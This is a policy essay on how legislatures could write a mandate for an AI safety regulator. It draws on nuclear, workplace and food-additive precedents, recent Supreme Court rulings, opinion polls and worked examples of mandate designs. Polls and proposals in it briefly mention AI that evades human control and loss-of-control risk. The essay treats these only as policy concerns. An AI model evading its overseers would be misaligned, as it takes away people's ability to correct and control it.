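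The Supreme Court refused to hear *Allstates Refractory Contractors, LLC v. Su* in July 2024. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that he would have taken the case, but only Justice Thomas (2024) explained his disagreement. He thought the Occupational Safety and Health Act might be the broadest delegation in federal law, since OSHA claims authority over everything from lawnmower design to contact between trainers and whales at SeaWorld. He compared it to letting the tax authority impose any tax it considers "appropriate" on a person.

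The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case set no precedent and did not endorse OSHA's mandate. The Sixth Circuit's decision stands, and other appeals courts have rejected similar challenges, but Justice Thomas counted at least five justices who had shown interest in reconsidering the law on delegation. An AI statute that copied OSHA's wording would probably survive a challenge for now, but it would be safer if it defined the harms and limited the agency's power.

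### How "adequate protection" got a number

Nuclear power offers the closest American precedent for a single safety mandate. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety but does not define it. In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC later said it had "only one mission", to provide reasonable assurance that any civilian use of nuclear energy adequately protects the public and the environment.

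For years, the agency judged adequacy mainly by whether a plant met its detailed engineering rules. After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the Commission set out to state how much risk it would accept. The NRC's history of the effort includes proposals from the Electric Power Research Institute, which the power industry funds, and the reactor company General Atomic. In 1982, the NRC published a discussion paper and a proposed policy. The draft gave the NRC's "preliminary views on the acceptable level of risks" and on the trade-off between safety and cost. The NRC issued a trial version in 1983, and the Commission approved the final goals in June 1986, about eight weeks after the Chernobyl disaster.

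The broad aim, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported, was that people should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from nuclear plants. The NRC turned this into two numerical objectives:

- For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For the population near a plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

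In the 1980s, about five in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, and about two in 1,000 died of cancer. The objectives therefore allowed a yearly risk of about one in two million for prompt death and one in 500,000 for fatal cancer. Engineers can check a plant against these figures by estimating how often its pumps, valves and operators might fail together, how much radiation would escape, and how many people nearby would die.

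The Commission chose the figure of 0.1% rather than calculating it. Many people in the industry thought 1% more appropriate, but the Commission preferred a share so small that people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry about it. That is a sensible way to think about fairness between a plant's neighbours and everyone else, but it is a value choice made by five appointed commissioners. Tucker would welcome their several years of wide consultation, but not the fact that Congress never voted on the number.

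The goals were in a policy statement, not a regulation, so a plant could not break the law merely by missing one. But an NRC (1998) paper records that in 1990 the Commission told its staff to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough". The staff then built the goals, whose numbers no legislator had approved, into its methods for deciding which new requirements were worth imposing on reactor owners.

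The goals' two objectives also omit environmental damage, which the 1998 paper discussed and which Chernobyl had shown could be a major social consequence of an accident. The objectives limit the risk to each person, not the total number of deaths. Two identical plants could both meet them by posing the same risk to an average neighbour, even if one stood beside a village and the other beside a city. Someone who fears large disasters more than scattered deaths would want a different measure. People weighing the risks of AI models have the same disagreement.

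In 2024, large majorities of both parties in Congress passed the ADVANCE Act. The Act kept the requirement of adequate protection but ordered the NRC to rewrite its mission statement. The NRC must now regulate efficiently and in a way that does not "unnecessarily limit" the civilian use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. In January 2025, it adopted a new statement that describes protecting the public by "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology.

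Supporters of the ADVANCE Act's change thought that an agency with one mission had too little reason to care about plants that were never built. If the NRC approved a dangerous reactor, people would blame it, but few would notice if a slow review led a company to burn gas instead. An AI regulator whose only duty was safety would have the same incentive to delay useful models. People who think a single objective makes regulators too cautious can therefore cite the Act as evidence against one.

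The new duty to avoid unnecessary limits is less troubling than an unranked list of goals, because a plant must still provide adequate protection before it can operate. But what counts as "adequate" has always depended on judgement, and commissioners with this added duty may judge it differently. Congress changed the agency's priorities without saying whether 0.1% was still appropriate.

### When Congress chose zero

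Congress left officials no discretion over how much cancer risk from food additives was acceptable. The Delaney Clause of 1958 treats as unsafe any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Congress passed a similar clause for colourings in 1960. The rule looks excellent by Tucker's standards, because elected politicians made the value choice and anyone can understand the rule.

The rule became less workable as chemists learned to detect much smaller traces of chemicals and laboratories found that more substances caused tumours in animals at high doses. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moved to ban saccharin, then the main artificial sweetener in American food, after rats that ate large amounts developed bladder tumours. Dieters and diabetics protested, and within months Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label instead.

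In the 1980s the FDA tried to approve two dyes whose risks it considered trivial. It estimated the lifetime cancer risk from one of them, Orange No. 17, at no more than one in 19 billion, which is one-nineteenth of the risk Justice Stevens had called plainly insignificant. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court ruled against the FDA because Congress had made no exception for tiny risks.

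The FDA could not decide how much risk was acceptable, but it had some discretion over what counted as an additive. In 1982 it decided that the clause applied to an additive as a whole and not to each impurity in it, so the agency could approve an additive that contained a trace of a carcinogen if the additive itself did not cause cancer.

For pesticides, the rule sometimes made food more dangerous, because it could keep out a new pesticide with a very small cancer risk while farmers went on using a riskier old one. After another court applied the clause strictly to pesticide residues in 1992, Congress exempted them from it in 1996 without a dissenting vote. This replaced a precise rule that was almost forty years old with a vague standard, "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result", which again leaves officials to decide how much certainty is reasonable.

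The clause still governs other additives. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew approval of the dye Red No. 3 because it caused cancer in male rats, although the agency said the mechanism does not occur in humans. Some people will think this is excessive, and others will ask why anyone should accept even a remote risk for the sake of a food's color. The rule at least makes it clear that Congress is responsible for that decision.

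The Delaney Clause caused trouble more because it had no way to adapt than because it was clear. A zero-risk rule for AI would fail much sooner, because testers can almost always find a way for a capable model to contribute to harm. A less strict numerical limit could also become outdated, as the computation thresholds in American AI laws already have.

### What American courts now allow

Three recent decisions have changed the legal position of any new federal regulator. The first, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, they had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024, four days before it declined to hear *Allstates*, as E&E News' *Supreme Court rejects case that would have handcuffed Congress* noted.

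Agencies still have some discretion, because the Court accepted that Congress can expressly let an agency define a term, or use words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" that leave it flexibility. It is unclear whether "safe" is such a word. If an AI regulator decided that safety included emotional dependence on chatbots, a company could argue that this was a question of law for a judge. If the court agreed, a mandate that didn't define safety would leave the value choice to judges. Federal judges are also unelected, and they are much harder to remove than agency officials. A company could also invoke the "major questions" doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic importance. A ban on a leading AI model might well be such a decision.

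In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court kept the intelligible principle test. The case concerned a fund through which telephone companies help pay for service in poor and rural areas. Congress had not capped the fund, but had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect a "sufficient" amount and had described which services and users the fund should support. Six justices found this enough, because Congress had set both a general policy and boundaries on the agency's power. A bare instruction to keep AI safe would supply a policy but hardly any boundaries, whereas California's definition of catastrophic risk would supply both.

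The same case matters for the private assessors in the FRONTIER Act. A private company calculates how much money the telephone fund needs, and the challengers called this an unlawful delegation to a private body. The Court disagreed because the company is subordinate to the FCC, which makes the final decisions. By that reasoning, an independent verification organisation could probably advise on whether a model's risk is acceptable, provided a public official made the final decision. A bill that let the assessor block a model would be harder to defend.

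The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* raised a more basic difficulty for an independent federal regulator. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission without giving any of the reasons the law required, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for him 6–3. It overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent behind most independent agencies, and held that the president must be able to remove officials who exercise executive power at will. Writing rules, investigating companies and suing them all count as executive power.

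The ruling left the Federal Reserve's position open because of the Fed's distinct history. According to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, the Court ruled against Trump in a separate, narrow decision about a Federal Reserve official because his administration had not let her argue her case. The dissenters in Slaughter expected dozens of other bodies, including the NRC, to come under presidential control. Future presidents may therefore be able to replace NRC commissioners who refuse to change the 0.1% benchmark.

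So Congress apparently could not give an AI regulator the power to block models and also protect its leaders from dismissal. It might still be able to protect the leaders of a body that only investigated and informed Congress, since the Supreme Court distinguished such work from enforcement. Slaughter does not bind other countries. It also does not stop California from creating an independent agency, because it concerns the federal Constitution's rules for the president.

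The decision therefore gives a federal AI regulator the strengths and weaknesses of a ministry. Voters could hold the president responsible for the regulator's choices, but the president could dismiss an official who obstructed a favoured company. Gorsuch, who joined the majority, accepted that policymaking "almost always requires tradeoffs between competing values", even when experts do it. He warned that the broad powers Congress gave to independent agencies now belong in effect to the president.

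### How far the analogy reaches

The older laws show that a regulator can work under a contested word. Officials, judges and sometimes Congress made each word specific enough to apply, even while people continued to disagree about it.

| Field | Words in the statute | Number used | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | "Safe or healthful" (1970) | Risk of death of 1 in 1,000 over a working life | OSHA, from a judge's example |
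| Nuclear plants | "Adequate protection" (1954) | 0.1% of comparable risks | The NRC's commissioners |
| Ozone | "Adequate margin of safety" (1970) | 0.070 parts per million since 2015 | The EPA's administrator |
| Cancer-causing food additives | Not "safe" if they cause cancer (1958) | Zero | Congress |

But these regulators had a narrower question to answer than an AI safety regulator would. Although OSHA covers almost every American business, its job is to protect employees from injury and illness at work. It isn't expected to decide whether a factory's products weaken democracy. The NRC deals with radiation, and these EPA standards deal with a short list of pollutants. In each case Congress had largely settled which harms count and where they come from, and had left open mainly how much harm to accept. A law that only required a regulator to keep AI safe would leave all three questions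 open.

The analogy therefore supports a mandate in which the legislature has already chosen the harms, but gives little support to one whose only stated objective is "safety". "Material" in California's definition of catastrophic risk is probably no vaguer than "significant" in the benzene case, and a regulator could set a numerical threshold for it in much the same way.

Older regulators also had better evidence. OSHA could consult decades of medical studies of workers, but it still could not establish the risk of benzene at ten parts per million. Nuclear regulators are a more encouraging comparison, because they were able to set goals for disasters that had hardly ever happened. Engineers knew how a reactor worked and how often its parts failed, which made this possible. No one can yet break down an AI model into parts with known failure rates, and a terrorist who wants to misuse a model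 will look for weaknesses the testers missed.

The older agencies also had time to work out what their mandates meant. The Atomic Energy Act was 32 years old when the Commission adopted its safety goals, and OSHA needed ten years from its first proposal to secure a lower limit for benzene. That delay left workers exposed at the old limit. AI companies release new models every few months, so a regulator that took ten years to settle what "significant" meant would be judging systems that did not exist when it began.

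Even a mandate that works well may lack democratic legitimacy. Judges applying the intelligible principle test ask whether Congress gave an agency enough guidance to satisfy the Constitution, without considering whether citizens accepted the resulting value choices or could have found out who made them, as Tucker's stricter test requires. Congress could have overruled the 0.1% goal at any time since 1986, and its silence is some evidence that elected politicians tolerate it. That silence is weak evidence of public approval, because most people who live near a reactor have probably never heard of the goal.

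## Whether people agree on enough to give a regulator one goal

The argument against a single safety mandate depends on the premise that people's preferences about AI harms differ and change over time. It would be weaker if nearly everyone agreed about one part of safety, such as preventing mass deaths, because a legislature could then make that part the regulator's goal. Tucker wrote in The Regulatory Review that many fields lack the agreement needed to justify an independent agency.

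Americans can appear almost unanimous about AI or badly divided, depending on what a poll asks. Someone who wants a harm prevented may not think it matters more than other harms, and even someone who ranks it first may not accept the sacrifices needed to prevent it. An agency with one goal would have to act on all three judgements.

### What people want prevented

The strongest agreement appears in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely American voters. It found that 86% wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. It also found that 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI was serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it, and 82% thought companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. Democrats and Republicans differed by at most five points on each statement.

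These figures probably exaggerate the agreement, since people tend to say yes to reasonable-sounding statements and none of the three statements mentioned a drawback. The institute also asked voters to choose between policies, which is a harder test of agreement. One option required companies to guard against extreme risks, including bioweapons and AI that evades human control. The other imposed no regulation and held users responsible for anything illegal. Voters chose the safeguards by 78% to 8%. They also preferred the safeguards to a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, by 66% to 21%.

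People can want safeguards without expecting a disaster. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters reported in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. YouGov found that 41% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race, though its question was not only about AI.

General worry about AI has been fairly stable. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and the figure has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023. It was 37% in 2021, when the question was worded differently. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people twice in 2026, about four months apart. Their answers about AI's effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64 between the two interviews, where 1 would mean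 that nobody's position shifted relative to anyone else's. These opinions were about as stable as how often people used AI, which had a correlation of 0.66.

Views on particular policies move faster. Between the same two Annenberg surveys, opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61%. Democrats have become more sceptical than Republicans of the federal government's ability to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). That reversal probably has more to do with who is president than with AI, but a new regulator would depend on public trust in its ability to regulate.

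### What people put first

In every survey that compares catastrophe with other harms, another harm comes first. The largest survey is by Anthropic (2026), which has an interest in the subject but used YouGov to question 51,993 Americans in late 2025. From a list of 20 possible harms, 64% worried about job loss, 56% about people becoming unable to think for themselves, and 52% about misinformation. No other harm worried a majority. Respondents mentioned crime, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue".

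Anthropic also asked how involved the government should be in eight areas. A majority wanted more than a minimal role in only two, privacy (56%) and child safety (52%). A regulator that followed these answers would start with present-day harms.

Other surveys had similar results. YouGov found that 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, twice the share who feared the end of the human race. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* compared 16 concerns and found misinformation, scams and authoritarian control at the top. Annenberg found in summer 2026 that 69% expected AI to harm privacy, 61% children's safety online and 58% jobs, but it did not ask about catastrophe.

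This evidence is limited because worry mixes probability with severity. Someone may worry more about losing her job than about an engineered epidemic because the epidemic seems unlikely. She may still want a public agency to work on the epidemic first, since she can look for another job herself. A better survey would ask people to divide a regulator's budget among bioweapons, fraud, biased decisions and harm to children.

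AI as a whole also ranks low among public issues. Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll put it in their top two issues, so most of those who thought extinction likely did not treat AI as a priority. Fox News (2026) found in March that 66% of voters were extremely or very concerned about AI, compared with 86% for inflation and 81% for healthcare. AI's low ranking matters because Tucker relies on the public to notice whether officials meet their goal.

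### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

Critics often say that talk of existential risk distracts people from harms already happening. If they are right, giving a regulator a mandate to prevent catastrophes might weaken support for dealing with other harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

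In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated whether AI was capable of causing each outcome. In the second, they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. In the third, they answered all of these questions.

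The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points. The best support for the distraction theory comes from the second experiment, in which people who read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses tested, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

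Participants in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but gave both about the same score for impact. Since it would be strange to believe that an existential catastrophe matters no more than misinformation, participants may have given a high score to anything serious. This is another reason not to read such ratings as priorities.

The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or fraud, at least in the short term. They are much weaker evidence about institutions, because a participant can give both kinds of harm high scores without choosing between them, while a regulator has to divide one budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the findings do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

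Another version of the distraction theory is that talk of extinction attracts investment by making AI sound powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT increased interest and investment in AI, and the faster development then made more people worry about existential risk.

Researchers seem more divided than the public, though less so than the usual figure suggests. That figure comes from Roytburg and Miller, who found that 83% of collaborations stay within safety or within ethics. They also classified authors by the terms in their papers, and 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. However, the links between the fields depend on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors joining safety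 researchers to ethics researchers. A regulator would have to recruit from these groups, and if it hired mainly from one, it could easily adopt that group's priorities without announcing any decision.

### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

People often support the same rule for different reasons. One voter may want to protect endangered species because she thinks animals have rights, and another because a rare plant might yield a medicine. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such agreements "incompletely theorized agreements" in a 1995 article of that name. He thought they help people with different values live under the same laws. He also recognised that people can accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires. Almost everyone agrees that murder is wrong, for example, but people still disagree about abortion.

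People can agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied this idea to the division between researchers who study AI's near-term harms and those who study its long-term ones. They recommend such agreements when a practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. Their examples include limits on technologies that let authorities secretly shape what people believe. One supporter might worry about commercial surveillance today and another about a future regime using AI to impose its values permanently, but both could vote for the same limits.

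They also give historical examples. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept to a few concrete policy goals and helped lay the groundwork for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and arguably lost influence as a result.

Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement that leaves out the reasons for it may break down when a case arises that nobody discussed. It may also end a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. Most relevant here, they warn that people may agree only on vague words. They contrast a certification scheme that names particular tests with a statement that developers "should ensure responsible AI development". A duty to "keep AI safe" is much closer to the vague statement. Its supporters would agree on the wording but not discover what they disagreed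 about until the regulator first blocked a model.

### The bills and the 2026 elections

American bills on frontier AI provide some evidence that politicians can agree on a narrower rule. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated the June 2026 federal draft together, and the FRONTIER Act that followed was also bipartisan. California and New York adopted the same definition, but this is weaker evidence because Democrats control both states.

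The agreement behind the FRONTIER Act is also limited. Its sponsors settled which disasters count but not how to weigh risks against benefits, so two members of Congress could support the bill and still disagree about almost every model it might apply to. Few members have had to vote on it yet.

November's midterm elections tested public opinion more directly. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that the side opposing data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in those votes. People's reasons varied widely. Some objected to electricity bills or water use, and focus group participants called the buildings "soulless" or wondered whether they would be used for surveillance.

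Opposition to data centres was an incompletely theorized agreement on a large scale, since people supported the same outcome for different reasons, but they agreed only about the buildings. Someone who votes against a data centre because of her electricity bill has not endorsed an agency to prevent epidemics. She has not accepted much of a cost either, since blocking the data centre may save her money.

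It is also unclear how much AI affected the elections for Congress. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that only 1% of voters named AI as the issue that drove their vote. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. The difference between the questions probably explains most of the gap, because someone who voted mainly because of prices could still call AI a major factor.

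Campaign spending is also hard to interpret. By Gage's count, political groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million, $44.4 million of it by groups that favour AI safety or oppose the industry on populist grounds. But Gage's guide lists AI safety, AI ethics and two kinds of populist as separate factions. All 11 candidates whom the populist groups targeted lost, though many candidates lost that night for reasons unconnected with AI.

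Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters backed guardrails. That may well be true, but it doesn't establish which harms they wanted guardrails against. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the winners to divide over AI policy because so many different types of Democrat were elected. The elections made legislation more likely, but they didn't show which harm a regulator should put first.

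### What people would pay

In a Gallup survey, 80% of Americans said they wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that a majority supported stricter rules even if China might take the lead, though Republicans were more reluctant.

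The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI is not a polarised issue. That seems right for views on AI's dangers, but less so for views on what the government should do.

| View | Survey | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| There should be a guaranteed off switch | AI Policy Institute | 88% | 83% |
| Worried about job loss | Anthropic | 67% | 62% |
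| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | YouGov | 46% | 37% |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | Gallup | 88% | 79% |
| Government should be involved in developing and regulating AI | Anthropic | 79% | 68% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 80% | 58% |

The surveys used different samples, so small differences between the rows mean little. But the gap in the last row is more than four times the gap in the first. Even in the last row, most Republicans wanted more regulation.

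A bigger problem is that these questions don't specify how much people would have to give up. "More slowly" could mean a delay of a month or ten years. When Anthropic asked people to pick the three measures that would best ensure AI benefits humanity, 44% chose putting safety before growth, but only 27% chose slowing development for the sake of safety. Many people apparently like the principle of putting safety first more than they like slowing development, its most obvious consequence.

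Pursuing safety would set back some things people value highly. Curing diseases was the most popular hope for AI in Anthropic's survey, with 48% putting it in their top three. A regulator that held back a model because it might help a bioterrorist could also delay a cancer drug. Preventing misuse can also require surveillance, because a company that wants to catch someone designing a weapon may have to monitor its users' conversations and report suspicious ones. YouGov found that 76% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on government surveillance.

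People also disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi cite an older survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. Someone who accepts that figure and someone who thinks the chance is one in a million can both want to prevent mass death, but they will not accept the same delay to a cancer drug to reduce that risk.

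Critics can therefore say that agreement about mass death proves little, since nobody is in favour of it and the disputes return once prevention requires sacrifices. This objection is serious, but it would also apply to inflation, Tucker's model case. Hardly anyone wants high inflation, yet many people are angry when a central bank raises interest rates and their mortgage payments go up. Tucker treats that as a reason to delegate. If the public accepted a limit on catastrophic risk and then resented the first delay, an independent agency that upheld the limit would be doing what it was set up to do.

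The comparison does not cover people who never accepted the limit. People who think the risk is too small to justify any delay, or who object on principle to companies reading private conversations, break no promise by opposing the regulator. Their dispute is about values, and Tucker would leave it to elected politicians. Existing polls cannot show how many people hold such views, because respondents have not yet lived with the burdens they were asked about.

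## Ways to write the mandate despite disagreement

A legislature that wants a law on AI safety has to write it while people still disagree about AI safety. It can settle each disagreement itself or leave it to an agency, a minister, a private assessor or a judge. Six designs divide these decisions differently, and American proposals from 2026 come close to several of them.

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A company has built a model that speeds up drug discovery but also helps people who want to make pathogens. It could sell the model to anyone, sell it only to vetted laboratories, or keep it off the market. Everyone accepts these yearly estimates:

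| Option | Lives saved by new drugs | Chance of an epidemic that kills one million | Expected deaths from the epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 500 |
| Vetted laboratories only | 1,500 | 1 in 20,000 | 50 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we count only expected lives, open release is the best option, by 50 lives a year. Anyone who thinks a death in a huge disaster counts about 11% more than a scattered death will prefer the vetted laboratories. Anyone who believes that no company may risk a million lives will want no release.

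### One narrow goal

A legislature could tell the regulator to prevent catastrophes and leave every other harm to other laws. The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June does this. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* proposes limiting federal standards to a similar list that omits automated research.

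Under this design, the legislature chooses the harms, but somebody still has to choose the level of risk. In one of several options Anthropic offers for blocking dangerous models, an agency could fine a developer or stop it from releasing further models if the developer's own risk assessment or an independent evaluation had found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite the safeguards. Anthropic also suggests forbidding the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. That would stop officials from stretching their powers, but it would leave the evaluator to decide whether a chance of 1 in 2,000 is significant. To prevent companies from choosing a lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Two honest evaluators could still disagree about the drug model, and whether the agency could act would then depend on which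 one was assigned.

The grounds for blocking a model do not mention benefits. If the evaluator considered a risk of 1 in 2,000 significant and 1 in 20,000 insignificant, the company could sell only to vetted laboratories, even though open release would save 500 more lives. The agency would get no credit for the 1,500 lives those sales would save, so it would have little reason to object if an evaluator found even the smaller risk significant.

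Outsiders could monitor the process better than the result. Under Anthropic's proposal, developers would publish risk reports at least every six months, and evaluators would publish reviews of them. But reports of serious incidents, which are probably the best evidence of how close a disaster came, would go to the government and be exempt from public records laws.

### Whether the other harms still have a law

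Leaving other harms to other laws works only if those laws exist and remain in force. Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. The June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have preempted for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. According to Bullock, development included evaluating a model before release and deciding whether it met safety thresholds. The draft exempted generally applicable laws and "post-deployment activities".

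Under that wording, a state could probably still require chatbots to direct suicidal users to a crisis line, because that rule concerns a product already in use. But a court might well find that federal law overrode a state requirement that companies test new models for a tendency to encourage suicide. Federal law would not require those tests either, because suicides fall outside its definition of catastrophic risk. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would also displace an existing California law, which makes companies disclose summaries of their training data and has little to do with mass deaths.

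In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the draft turned the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. The head of another safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but opposed the preemption. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* for a single federal statute that preempts state law, because differing state rules have proved costly and confusing for other digital technologies.

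Both complaints are reasonable, and they partly concern different laws. The public gains little when a company writes several slightly different versions of the same catastrophic risk report. Bullock would therefore accept a federal law that replaced only state rules on catastrophic risk, and replaced them with strong federal ones, but he doubts that a court would read the June wording so narrowly. Anthropic's framework would similarly allow preemption only if the federal regime were at least as rigorous as the framework's strongest measures, and only for the functions that Congress had expressly taken over.

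The FRONTIER Act has moved toward preserving state AI laws. Its July text limited preemption to three functions and left states their rules on deployment, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, and the November revision would let stronger state laws stand. In September, Senate negotiators were instead working on a draft that would override state AI laws. That month, ARI (2026) published a letter in which a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards.

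A narrow mandate therefore doesn't have to leave other harms uncovered, but it does if Congress combines it with broad preemption.

### Ranked objectives

A legislature that wants one regulator to deal with several harms, or to consider benefits, could rank the regulator's objectives. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists six principles proposed by Senator Maria Cantwell, including enforceable standards for catastrophic risks, protections for children and support for workers. If Congress gave all six to one agency without ranking them, officials would decide each year how to divide staff time between, for example, protecting children and preventing catastrophes.

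Strict ranking removes that discretion, but it can produce terrible decisions. Suppose the law's first objective is to minimise the chance of catastrophe and its second is to save lives through useful AI. The regulator must then keep the drug model off the market, because any release carries some risk. It would have to do so even if better safeguards cut the chance of an epidemic to one in a billion a year. Blocking the model would then prevent one expected death every thousand years, while 1,500 people whom the model could have saved would die every year. The second objective could matter only when two options were exactly equally dangerous, which would almost never happen.

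The remedy is to make the first objective a limit that the regulator can meet, because it could never finish minimising risk. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, releasing the drug model openly fails and selling it only to vetted laboratories passes. The second objective then favours selling to the laboratories over selling to nobody. The legislature makes the main value choices, and outsiders can check whether the regulator applied the objectives in order.

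A limit also makes the regulator treat nearly equal risks differently, regardless of the benefits. If the limit were 1 in 10,000, the regulator would have to block a model with a 1-in-9,900 chance of killing a million people, even if it saved 50,000 lives a year. It would have to approve a model with a 1-in-10,100 chance of killing a million people that saved only ten lives a year, even though the expected number of deaths would be about 99. A legislature could reduce this problem by letting the regulator weigh benefits when the risk falls within a band, say between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 20,000. But a wider band would return more of the value choice to officials.

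### Separate bodies for separate harms

A legislature could create two regulators if "safety" covers two different goals. In the book extract that Money and Banking reprints, Tucker would allow an agency several missions only if they are intrinsically connected, each justifies independence on its own, and combining them brings materially better results. Preventing bioweapons and preventing unfair lending seem to fail the first condition.

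Financial regulation offers a precedent for splitting a mandate between agencies. After the 2008 crisis, Congress moved consumer protection from the Federal Reserve to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Money and Banking argues that the move probably helped protect the Fed's independence, because consumer protection is politically explosive, and notes that Tucker considers the new bureau too independent. AI regulators could likewise have different degrees of independence. A country not bound by the US Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter* could insulate from political control a body that enforced a fixed limit on catastrophic risk, and leave the body for present-day harms under a minister.

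Elected politicians would choose between harms when they set the two bodies' budgets, and the public could compare the budgets. Each body's record would also be easier to judge than a combined one.

The main difficulty is deciding who handles a borderline case. When the hospital model in the earlier example kills 200 patients, the catastrophe body may call it a medical accident, and the medical regulator may be unable to inspect the model. The drug model creates the opposite problem, because too many officials have an interest in it. The catastrophe body would probably prefer no release because of the pathogens, while the health department would want open release because of the drugs. Neither would have a duty to find the compromise of selling to vetted laboratories.

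Two American bills could create this kind of conflict inside one government. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. If both became law, the commerce secretary could leave a model on sale while Homeland Security ordered the company to shut it down.

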